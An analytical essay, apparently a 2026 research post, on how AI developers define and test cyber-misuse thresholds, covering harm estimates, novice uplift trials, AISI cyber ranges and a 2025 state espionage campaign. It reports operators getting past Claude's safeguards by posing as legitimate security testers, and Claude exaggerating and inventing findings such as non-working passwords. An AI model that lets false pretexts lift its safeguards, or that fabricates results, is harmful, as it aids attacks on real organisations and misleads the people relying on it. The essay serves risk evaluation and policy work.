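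The choice of operation determines which attackers can show improvement. The state unit would succeed nearly every time against a clinic with no security staff, so the model could add little. Beginners might fail every time against a closely guarded power company, with or without the model.

### Adding up the harm

Google's current cyber threshold, "additional expected harm at severe scale", requires more than success rates. A tester also has to estimate how many attackers there are, how often they try and how much damage each success does:

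added harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × added chance of success × harm per success

The table below combines the first two factors into attempts per year and uses a cost of $50 million for each successful attack. These figures are invented too.

| Attacker | Attempts per year | Added chance of success | Extra successes per year | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 1,000 | 3.9% | 39 | $1.95 billion |
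| Criminal team | 200 | 15% | 30 | $1.5 billion |
| State unit | 20 | 6% | 1.2 | $0.06 billion |
| Total | 1,220 | | about 70 | about $3.5 billion |

Beginners fail 96% of the time with the model, yet they account for more than half of the added harm because they try so often. If they made 100 attempts a year instead of 1,000, the total added harm would halve to about $1.8 billion, and most of it would come from the criminals. The model and its test results would be the same in either case, so testing the model can't show how many beginners will try.

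The formula also assumes that no one new takes up hacking because of the model. If the model doubled the beginners' attempts to 2,000, they would succeed 80 times a year instead of once, and the total added harm would rise to about $5.5 billion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by calculating the total harm from each type of attack with AI and subtracting the total without it.

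The assumption that every success causes $50 million of harm is also crude, since a state unit would probably choose more valuable targets. The unit would add as much harm as the beginners if each of its successes caused about $1.6 billion of harm.

Even if people agreed on the total, they might not agree on whether it is "severe", because Google gives no figure for that term. The $3.5 billion total is above the $1 billion figure in California's law, but the law's figure applies to a single incident, and none of the 70 attacks comes close to it. The total is also far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

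Anterola and colleagues ran into the same difficulties when they estimated the harm from real attacks. They took the annual global cost of cybercrime to be about $500 billion, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and estimated that giving the public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. About 73% of the added harm came from the lowest two of their five attacker tiers, through phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware. They acknowledge that this share reflects how they built their estimate and isn't an independent finding. They also left out any benefit to defenders, who may be best equipped against these common attacks. If better defences cancelled all the added harm from the two lowest tiers, about $18 billion a year would remain.

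Experts don't agree much on the numbers that go into such a calculation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack using the same four factors. For one of them, nine security experts estimated how AI would change each factor, discussed their answers and estimated again. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success, partly because a probability can't go above 100%, while a number of attackers has no such limit. But a developer whose threshold is about expected harm must estimate the three quantities they disagreed about most.

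Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps low-level or high-level attackers more, so a developer can't safely assume that beginners gain the most and test only them. The researchers don't yet recommend using their exact figures for decisions, which seems right given how much the experts disagreed.

OpenAI's thresholds don't depend on this sum in the same way. Testers can find out whether a model automates an attack on a hardened target without knowing how many people would use it, although "bottlenecks to scaling" does concern the volume of attacks. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google's. The invented results above don't show whether a model automates attacks, because they describe people using a model rather than a model working alone.

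### Why ruling out is harder than confirming

A threshold that names no attacker is most naturally read to mean that a model crosses it when any attacker gains enough. One well-documented case can then confirm that the model has crossed. To show that it has not, a developer has to consider every plausible attacker and operation. In the invented example, a tester who set the required gain at ten percentage points and looked only at beginners and the state unit would wrongly clear the model.

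A model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks an ability, even when there is only one attacker to consider. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model. With more training or better software around it, the model may succeed at tasks it failed. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds on a model's ability and leaving a safety margin.

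Testers would have less to check if the threshold named the attacker. For misuse, they only need to consider abilities that human users could draw out of the model, and beginners could draw out much less than a state could.

*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what a developer must show to argue that a model can't cause unacceptable harm. Testers must first identify dangerous ways to use the model, then design tasks the model would have to complete to be dangerous in those ways. The model must fail these tasks even after training on them, and the developer needs evidence that such training reliably brings out the relevant abilities. The model must also remain incapable while in use, despite any changes to it. Finally, the testers must be good enough at finding dangerous strategies to compete with the model's users, which the developer can't show without deciding who those users are.

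Vague wording also makes it hard to confirm that a model has crossed a threshold, since a sceptic can always insist on a stricter reading. Many results therefore leave the developer unable to confirm or rule out a crossing, and developers often respond by treating the threshold as reached. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity and earlier for GPT-5 in biology, where it also lacked "definitive evidence". As a precaution, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached its lower weapons threshold.

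This rule is sensible because a developer that wrongly treats a model as safe may not find out until after an attack, while wrongly treating it as dangerous means paying for unnecessary security and refusing some legitimate requests. Adding safeguards may also be cheaper than running enough tests to show they aren't needed.

But precaution doesn't make up for vague wording. It only works if the developer admits to being in doubt, and a developer that adopts a convenient reading may feel no doubt. It could decide that "sufficient uplift" means more than the state unit's six points and report that the model is below the threshold. Outsiders also learn little from a precautionary finding about how dangerous a model is, since the same label can cover a borderline model and one far above the threshold.

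A threshold can describe the attacker and still be hard to apply. Anthropic described attackers in both of its weapons thresholds, but in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 it wrote that "it is hard to be confident" about whether a model passes the lower one. Anthropic also acknowledged that, on a literal reading of the higher threshold, "many models already" gave "significant help" to the teams it described, though it thought this reading missed the risks it cared about. The problem was the word "significant". The current version of the higher threshold depends on whether the team could manage without a rare specialist, which is a much clearer test.

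### The case for leaving room for judgement

Some developers defend qualitative thresholds. According to METR, Microsoft writes in its framework that they offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while understanding of AI risk is still developing. A numerical threshold can also become outdated, as one tied to a Cybench score would have.

These are good reasons not to write a particular test into a threshold, but they don't justify leaving the attacker undefined. A threshold could specify "a person with no security training, compared with the tools of 2021", and that description would still be usable after every current benchmark was obsolete. Testers could replace an old test with a harder one and still measure how much a model helps the same kind of person. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons already specifies a person and a baseline in this way.

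*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, similarly distinguishes tests from capability thresholds. It describes tests as proxies for the thresholds, which "may be fairly abstract". But a proxy has to stand for something, so if one year's test measures how much a model helps amateurs and the next year's measures how much it helps experts, the developer has in effect changed the threshold, perhaps without intending to.

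*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* distinguishes frameworks that help a company learn to manage risk from frameworks that let outsiders hold it to account. Loose wording may suit the first purpose, but it suits the second poorly, because it is hard to prove that a company ignored a threshold if nobody can say when a model crosses it. Accountability matters more now that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

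Developers could explain their judgements without giving up discretion. They could set fixed definitions of the attacker and baseline, let experts weigh the results, and publish a reason whenever they change a definition. People would still disagree, but they would be assessing the same claim.

### How independent reviewers rate the thresholds

Independent reviewers have reached fairly similar conclusions about how measurable the thresholds are. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored Anthropic's policy (version 2.2), OpenAI's (version 2) and Google DeepMind's (version 3.0) from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. Two more researchers then checked all the scores for consistency.

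Anthropic scored 34% overall, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 50% for defining their thresholds in words and 25% for defining them in numbers, while Google DeepMind scored 25% and 10%. All three scored lower for stating how much risk they would accept, with OpenAI at 16%, Anthropic at 7% and Google DeepMind at 4%. Google DeepMind's scores fell from version 2.0 to 3.0, partly because it had merged two cyber thresholds into one and removed the figures.

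Low scores are not surprising, because the criteria come from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that AI frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds. A high score wouldn't prove that a threshold was safe, because the SaferAI researchers checked whether commitments were present, not whether they were well designed. A company could score well with a precise threshold that was far too high.

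The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts review evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June 2026. The experts gave each company letter grades, which the institute averaged. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. These grades cover not only thresholds but also how companies identify risks, treat them and make decisions. The recommendations on thresholds are that Anthropic should replace qualitative ones with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind should make theirs measurable. In an evidence sheet on the 2025 frameworks, the institute also found no clear link between particular tests and the thresholds set by Anthropic and OpenAI.

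Neither set of ratings has a separate score for cyber thresholds. Anthropic came first in both, although no version of its policy available to the reviewers included a cyber threshold.

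## Experiments on help to unskilled attackers

Researchers can test a threshold about amateurs directly. They recruit people with little security training, ask them to break into practice systems, let only some of them use the model, and compare the results.

Only two public trials appear to have tested whether AI helps novice hackers, and both used models from 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers and found only one trial, which Anthropic had run on biological weapons.

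### How to set up a trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger trial, which had 157 participants. RAND ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 for the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests AI models. Half of the participants could use AI tools, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All participants tried to complete three "attack chains", each a series of questions that led them through a whole attack. The challenges covered moving through networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

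Volunteers differ from criminals in ways that are hard to correct for. A volunteer paid for the day may give up when a task gets tedious, while a criminal who expects a large ransom may keep going for weeks.

Researchers also have to check how skilled the volunteers are, because a professional programmer might honestly call himself a beginner at hacking. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used CVs and records of past projects to pair people with similar experience, then randomly gave one person in each pair the AI. Pairing helps in a small trial, where two or three strong hackers in the same group could otherwise account for most of the result.

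The group without the model should have whatever tools the threshold's baseline allows. If the baseline is a search engine, the researchers must keep people away from chatbots, and many search engines now show AI-generated answers. Yu and colleagues recorded every participant's screen.

Safeguards are another problem, because a developer deciding whether a model needs them has to know what it can do without them. In the RAND trial, half of the people with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Such refusals are realistic in a test of how much a public chatbot helps amateurs today. Anthropic removed the safeguards for its trial on biological weapons.

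The RAND trial had an eight-hour time limit, but RAND's lowest attacker level, OC1, allows several days, which might be enough for a determined beginner to learn a lot.

### What the novices achieved

Aguirre and colleagues found little evidence that AI enabled people to complete whole attacks. Nearly everyone failed the harder attack chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and five points higher for participants with technical backgrounds. The estimated effects on completing chains were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

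Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either, and they are hard to interpret because the times exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, their slow times would make it look less helpful than it was.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" and think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue. This is real help, but an attacker who gets stuck after the first few steps does much less harm than one who finishes.

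The smaller trial was about "script kiddies", low-skilled attackers who traditionally rely on other people's programs. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues gave 38 novices eight tasks that required few resources and were within a novice's reach. The participants had code written by language models in some attempts and only the internet in the others.

With the code, participants got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. But when the researchers calculated an effect for each task and combined the eight, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. On that measure, a random participant with the code would beat one without it 59% of the time (confidence interval 46% to 72%), where 50% means no advantage.

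Che and colleagues also found that weaker participants gained the most. On average, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this gain may be due to chance, since people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next.

The two trials are broadly consistent. Models from 2025 seem to have helped novices get further into an attack, but neither trial gives strong evidence that they enabled novices to complete a difficult one. RAND's harder chains showed little about uplift because almost everyone in both groups failed them.

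### Contests and experiments with professionals

Other studies use hacking contests, which attract far more people than a trial. Hack The Box, a security training company, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day, 36-challenge contest. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams became much more productive with AI, but less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes.

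This is roughly the opposite of what the two trials suggest, but it is weaker evidence because nobody assigned the AI at random. If struggling teams were more likely to use it, AI would look harmful to beginners even if it helped them. "Less-skilled" also means something different here, since complete beginners rarely enter a three-day hacking contest. The result may still be real, because a beginner can copy an answer from a chatbot but may not notice when an agent has spent an hour on the wrong approach.

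*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 of the 95 people at a live contest and found that teams handed larger pieces of work to the AI as the contest went on. A short uplift trial might therefore end before people have learned to delegate. The study didn't measure uplift itself, because it examined people's trust and working habits and compared the teams with AI agents working alone.

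CyLab's *Skill or Shortcut* uses six years of records from a contest platform. Participants began to solve challenges faster in 2023, and the change accelerated in 2025 and 2026. The timing suggests that AI was the cause, but the records can't show how the same people would have done without it.

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 24 novices and 24 experts in reverse engineering. The researchers found that the benefit of AI varied with expertise and that unreliable answers could cancel it out. Reverse engineering is one stage of some attacks, so a novice who gets better at it may still be unable to break into a system.

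The clearest evidence that AI helps attackers comes from people who were already good at hacking. Yu and colleagues recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, in which companies pay someone to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Each had eight hours to attack a simulated company network. Half could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Of the 20 people with AI, 13 found weaknesses in the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. However, the highest individual score went to someone working without AI.

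Google DeepMind's original threshold about amateurs would not have covered this gain at all.

### Who counts as a novice

| Study | Participants | Their skill | Help from AI | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | Novices and "technical participants" | Chatbots from 2025 | On the easiest attack, 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants |
| Che and colleagues | 38 | Novices, standing in for script kiddies | Code from mid-2025 models | 0.88 more steps |
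| Basque and colleagues | 48 | 24 novices and 24 experts in reverse engineering | AI assistance | Benefit varied with expertise |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 | At least some practical experience of penetration testing | A coding agent | 13 of 20 got into the internal network, against 3 of 20 |
| Hack The Box, in IT Brief New Zealand | 1,078 teams | Contest entrants of varying skill | AI agents | Gains for experienced teams, weaker outcomes for less-skilled ones |

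These studies use "novice" for quite different people. In the RAND trial, novices were less skilled than the technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. A novice in a reverse-engineering experiment can presumably read some code. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) is a case study of one undergraduate with no hacking experience.

None of these definitions exactly matches the attackers in companies' frameworks or in RAND's levels. RAND's OC1 attacker is an amateur with "some limited professional expertise", so the novices in RAND's own trial may fall below its lowest level. If OpenAI applied its definition of a novice for biological risks to hacking, anyone with a basic technical background would qualify. Some of RAND's technical participants might therefore count as novices under OpenAI's definition, and the technical group gained only five points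 on the easiest chain.

Researchers can't sensibly pool the existing results into one estimate, because the experiments involved different people, tasks and kinds of help. A chatbot that answers questions, a finished piece of code and an agent that runs commands by itself leave very different amounts of work for the novice. The results are also in different units, such as an 18-point rise in completed attacks and a gain of 0.88 steps, but statisticians can convert these to a common scale.

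Future trials would be easier to combine if researchers published each participant's background, such as years of programming, security courses taken and the score on a short practical test. A developer could then pick out the participants who fit its own definition of an unskilled attacker. Aguirre and colleagues recommend standard benchmarks for uplift, which would give trials a common unit. They also want regulators to make developers report how much uplift their models provide.

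### How many people a trial needs

If 30 novices use a model and none completes the attack, the trial rules out success rates above about 10%, by the usual 95% standard. At a true rate of 10%, the chance of 30 failures would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. The trial gives little evidence about lower rates, so it doesn't show that the model is safe in novices' hands. As a rule of thumb, no successes among n people rules out rates above 3/n. Ruling out rates above 1% therefore takes about 300 people with no successes.

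A 1% success rate may sound harmless, but it would mean 100 break-ins if 10,000 beginners each tried once.

Showing that a model makes a difference also takes a lot of people when success is rare. A standard approximation for the number needed in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates with and without the model. The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real difference. If 4% of beginners succeed with the model and 0.1% without it, the formula gives a required size of about 200 people per group. With 30 per group, there would be a 29% chance that nobody using the model succeeded, even though the model made success 40 times as likely.

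Suppose 20% of novices in the RAND trial would complete the easiest chain without AI and 38% would with it (both rates are invented). By the same formula, the trial would have needed about 96 novices in each group to detect this difference reliably. It had fewer than 80 people in each group, including the technical participants, so its lack of significant results is compatible with quite a large benefit from AI.

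Small trials can detect large differences in common outcomes. The gap between 13 and 3 out of 20 in the experiment by Yu and colleagues is unlikely to be due to chance. Measuring steps instead of completed attacks also helps, because it counts partial progress. But when the same people make several attempts, as in the trial by Che and colleagues, each attempt adds less information than a new person would.

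Cost is a poor reason to keep trials small. Yu and colleagues paid each participant about $150. At that rate, paying 400 people would cost $60,000, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models. Experts would also have to build the tasks and supervise the tests, but the bigger problem is how long trials take. RAND published its results in May 2026, about eight months after the trial began, and by then much better models were available.

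### Do agents make the attacker's skill irrelevant?

RAND soon gave the same challenges to AI agents, without the participants. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and beyond those they only supervised a little when a program got stuck. Not every solution was fully independent, because in one case a model used progress that another model had already made on the same target.

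A few months earlier, people given eight hours and a good chatbot had almost never solved the harder challenges. The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out such attacks. They did not test this on novices, but installing a program is much easier than learning to hack, and a chatbot can help with the installation.

*Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that hacking used to require skill, but ready-made tools gave some people the ability without the skill. AI is widening that gap quickly, since models can increasingly attack systems with minimal prompting. If so, developers may soon learn little from a trial with novices that they couldn't learn from running the agent alone. The novice may even lower the agent's performance. In a biology experiment, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*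 (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, but the models alone often did better still.

Agents are also much easier to test in large numbers. At the price RAND paid, 300 runs through all the challenges would cost under $6,000. The tests have to get harder quickly. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest cyber range AISI had built.

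A threshold about amateurs still applies when agents can attack on their own. If an agent can carry out an attack from a one-line request, amateurs gain more from it than anyone else, so the model has crossed the threshold. Trials with amateurs may become unnecessary for confirming that a model has crossed it. But when an agent fails alone, as Gemini 3 Pro did on Google's hardest challenges, researchers still need to find out whether it would succeed with a person's help.

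In the experiment with penetration testers, for example, Yu and colleagues also ran the agent without a human. It found 22 weaknesses, more than the average for either group of people, but it never got into the internal network. Of the 20 people using the same agent, 13 did get in. They and the other seven often told the agent what to try next or stopped it, and those who intervened more tended to score higher. This suggests that human skill still mattered. However, the agent ran alone only once, and seven of the 20 people using it also failed to get in, so its failure could easily be bad luck. A stronger model might also have succeeded alone.

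Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, and 85% said they would keep a human involved even if AI could do all the technical work. But the most common reason was to control risk and keep the AI within agreed limits, which a criminal has much less reason to care about. Fewer of them, about 41%, mentioned making decisions about the attack and understanding the target's systems. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) argues that capture-the-flag contests suit language models unusually well, and that models still need experienced people to guide them in professional work.

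A better reason to think people still matter is that the tests leave out much of what a criminal has to do. The researchers choose the target, so the attacker never has to work out which company is both vulnerable and worth attacking. Most practice systems also lack live defenders, which Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include. Staying hidden could be difficult for an agent that tries everything. In the penetration-testing experiment, the people with AI made 505 attempts on off-limits systems, while those without it made eight. In a real company, some of those attempts might have set off an alarm.

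To profit from a ransomware attack, the attacker also has to negotiate a payment, collect it and avoid arrest. An AI agent could advise on all three, but none of the trials tested whether a novice could follow the advice.

These remaining tasks require criminal experience more than technical skill. A fraudster who knows how to move stolen money but can't code might gain more from an agent than a computer science student would. Both could be "novices" in a trial that screens only for security training.

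## Testing for state-level hacking: simulated networks and real campaigns

No researcher can test a government's hacking unit with and without an AI model and publish the results, as RAND could with novices. Governments keep their best operations secret, and outsiders mostly learn about those that someone detected, so the public record probably understates what the best state hackers can do. States' abilities also vary enormously, and many probably can't reach even the lower of RAND's two tiers for leading cyber powers.

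Much of a state's advantage has little to do with breaking into computers. As the security company IOActive (2026) recounts, Britain and its partners warned in 2024 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had got into American energy, transport and water systems, apparently to prepare for disruptive attacks later. An operation like that takes people who can stay hidden for a long time, intelligence about which systems matter, and staff to maintain access, none of which can be measured by a test that lasts a day or two.

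"State-level" hacking could also mean two different things to a developer. A model might let a small group do what used to take a state, and testing for this requires comparing the model's work with a state's. Or a model might make states themselves more dangerous, and testing for that requires comparing a state's hackers with and without the model. Anthropic's old weapons threshold for "state programs" was about making states more dangerous. The public evidence on hacking is mostly about small groups catching up, and it relies on substitutes for a state's work: tasks that experts find hard, simulated networks and records of real campaigns.

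### Tasks graded by human skill

AISI sorts its hacking puzzles by the skill a person would need to solve them: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner or expert. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could solve expert puzzles before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at them.

An expert in this scheme is one person, but a state can assign many experts to the same problem. The puzzles also test one skill at a time. Mythos Preview can evidently do many of the separate jobs a state would need an expert for, but the score doesn't show whether it can combine them into an operation.

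AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and tracks how long a task the best models can complete. It calls the human times inexact predictors of what models find difficult, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete some that people find hard. By May 2026 the tasks were becoming too easy for the models. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that if AISI had lifted its limit on computing, models would have succeeded too often for it to estimate reliably how long a task they could complete.

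Irregular sets challenges on real software and hardware and grades them Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17% respectively. Neither model solved an Elite challenge.

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so Irregular's grades don't match how difficult the challenges are for models. This makes the score of zero on Elite challenges harder to interpret, since a model might solve one of them while failing many easier ones. Elite is the natural grade to check for state-level ability, but to show that it corresponds to that ability, Irregular would need to know how state hackers perform on the same challenges.

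### From small networks to Zero Energy

AISI began with public capture-the-flag puzzles and later built its own cyber ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the puzzles were unrealistic and too simple, and that they represented defenders' monitoring poorly.

The best known of the early ranges is The Last Ones, a simulated company network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from studying the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

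Mythos Preview initially failed on Cooling Tower, a range that tests attacks on industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so AISI cautioned that the failure didn't show it was bad at attacking control systems. A newer version that AISI received later completed both ranges.

The Last Ones involves twenty hours of work, which is very little for a state. RAND's OC4 operation involves 100 people for a year, or roughly 180,000 hours. Many of those people aren't hackers, so comparing the totals overstates the gap, but The Last Ones is still closer to a few days' work for one competent professional than to an OC4 operation.

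How far a model gets also depends on how much computing the tester uses. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial one. Each tenfold increase in computing added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. A government can afford many more of these increases than an amateur can, so a tester who wants to rule out state-level ability needs something like a state's budget.

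AISI's hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which two OpenAI models beat in December 2026. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. In the earlier ranges, the builders arranged flaws in a chain for the attacker to follow. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new range has stronger security and no planted attack route.

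The models began with a connection to the network but no passwords. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) give these results:

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
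|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The fastest successful run took about five hours (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

How the models worked may matter more than their scores. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on any earlier range. This behaviour is closer to the research that distinguishes a good state unit from a group that runs other people's programs.

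The range was still easier than a real hardened network. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but a mistake in the router's settings let them reach protected internal services directly. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the results show what someone could do with an unrestricted model rather than an ordinary account.

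An unrestricted model of somewhat lower ability is now available to anyone with suitable hardware. In July 2026, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, well below the best models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that by December, Kimi K3's successor had matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, and it thinks this gap has roughly held. If so, small groups could freely download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra during 2027, without getting past any company's checks.

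### Defenders and what a pass shows

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team to investigate or respond to alerts. AISI's earlier ranges had neither, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms in them.

CISA, the American government's cyber defence agency, ran the same simulated attack on a government services body and a water company at the same time, and their security teams responded very differently. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), staff at one organisation detected the first malicious program and took the affected machines offline within 2 to 20 minutes. At the other, nobody responded, and CISA's team eventually read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them. CISA's team still took over the Windows network and reached the most sensitive systems at both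 organisations.

So active defenders force an attacker to work quietly and recover from losses, even if they don't always stop the attack. State hackers are good at both, and a range without defenders doesn't test either skill.

A pass on Zero Energy does show what small groups could do. Someone with an unrestricted model and a few hundred dollars could break into a well-designed but unmonitored network without any hacking skill of their own, though they would still need to get the initial connection. A few years ago, such a break-in would probably have taken an experienced team.

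The same pass shows very little about how much the model would help a state, because AISI did not measure help to human attackers. A state unit that can already break into such a network might gain only speed and cheaper labour, but those could still matter if the unit used them to run ten operations instead of one.

A model's failure tells us even less about what states could do with it, because they can supply the better software, bigger budgets and human guidance that AISI thinks could improve the results. A state unit using GPT-5.6 Sol might have got into Zero Energy even though the model failed alone.

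### The espionage operation of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a few break-ins. It doesn't explain in the report how it traced the group to the Chinese state.

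Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from studying a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and developing an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. The operators got past Claude's safeguards partly by claiming to work for security companies running legitimate tests.

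The campaign is good evidence that AI can replace labour in a state operation, but weaker evidence that AI gave the group new abilities, because the group relied overwhelmingly on standard, publicly available hacking tools. No one outside the group knows how many of the 30 organisations it could have broken into without Claude.

Some of the operation still depended on people. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as passwords that didn't work. A beginner might waste days on claims that a professional would know to check. The group also seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer operations, which a lone hacker with the same software could not have done.

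Anthropic concluded that groups with less experience and fewer resources might now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. That may be right, but this operation doesn't establish it, because Anthropic describes the attackers as well resourced and professionally coordinated.

Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* warns that, as such attacks spread across many systems, no single provider, customer or agency will be able to reliably reconstruct an attack. A developer that judges a state's abilities from its own logs may miss what the state did elsewhere, which could well be the most sophisticated part.

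### What 832 banned accounts show about skill

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques into 14 broad categories, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Together, the accounts covered all 14 categories and 482 techniques. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques.

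GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a small difference. Guru and colleagues comment that using 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced and mature operation five years ago. But the study has no comparison group from that time, or of hackers who work without AI.

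The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up ratings for the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The ratings drew on activity across Anthropic's products, its automated safety systems and threat intelligence. Technical skill was one component of the score, so the researchers removed it before comparing skill with the rest. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the remaining score. The number of techniques was about as weakly correlated with risk, at 0.27.

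Skill may still matter despite this finding. The skill ratings are based partly on what people did with Claude, so a novice who gets Claude to write good malware may look more skilled than they are, and an expert who only asks for help with a few dull tasks may look less skilled. Such errors generally weaken a correlation.

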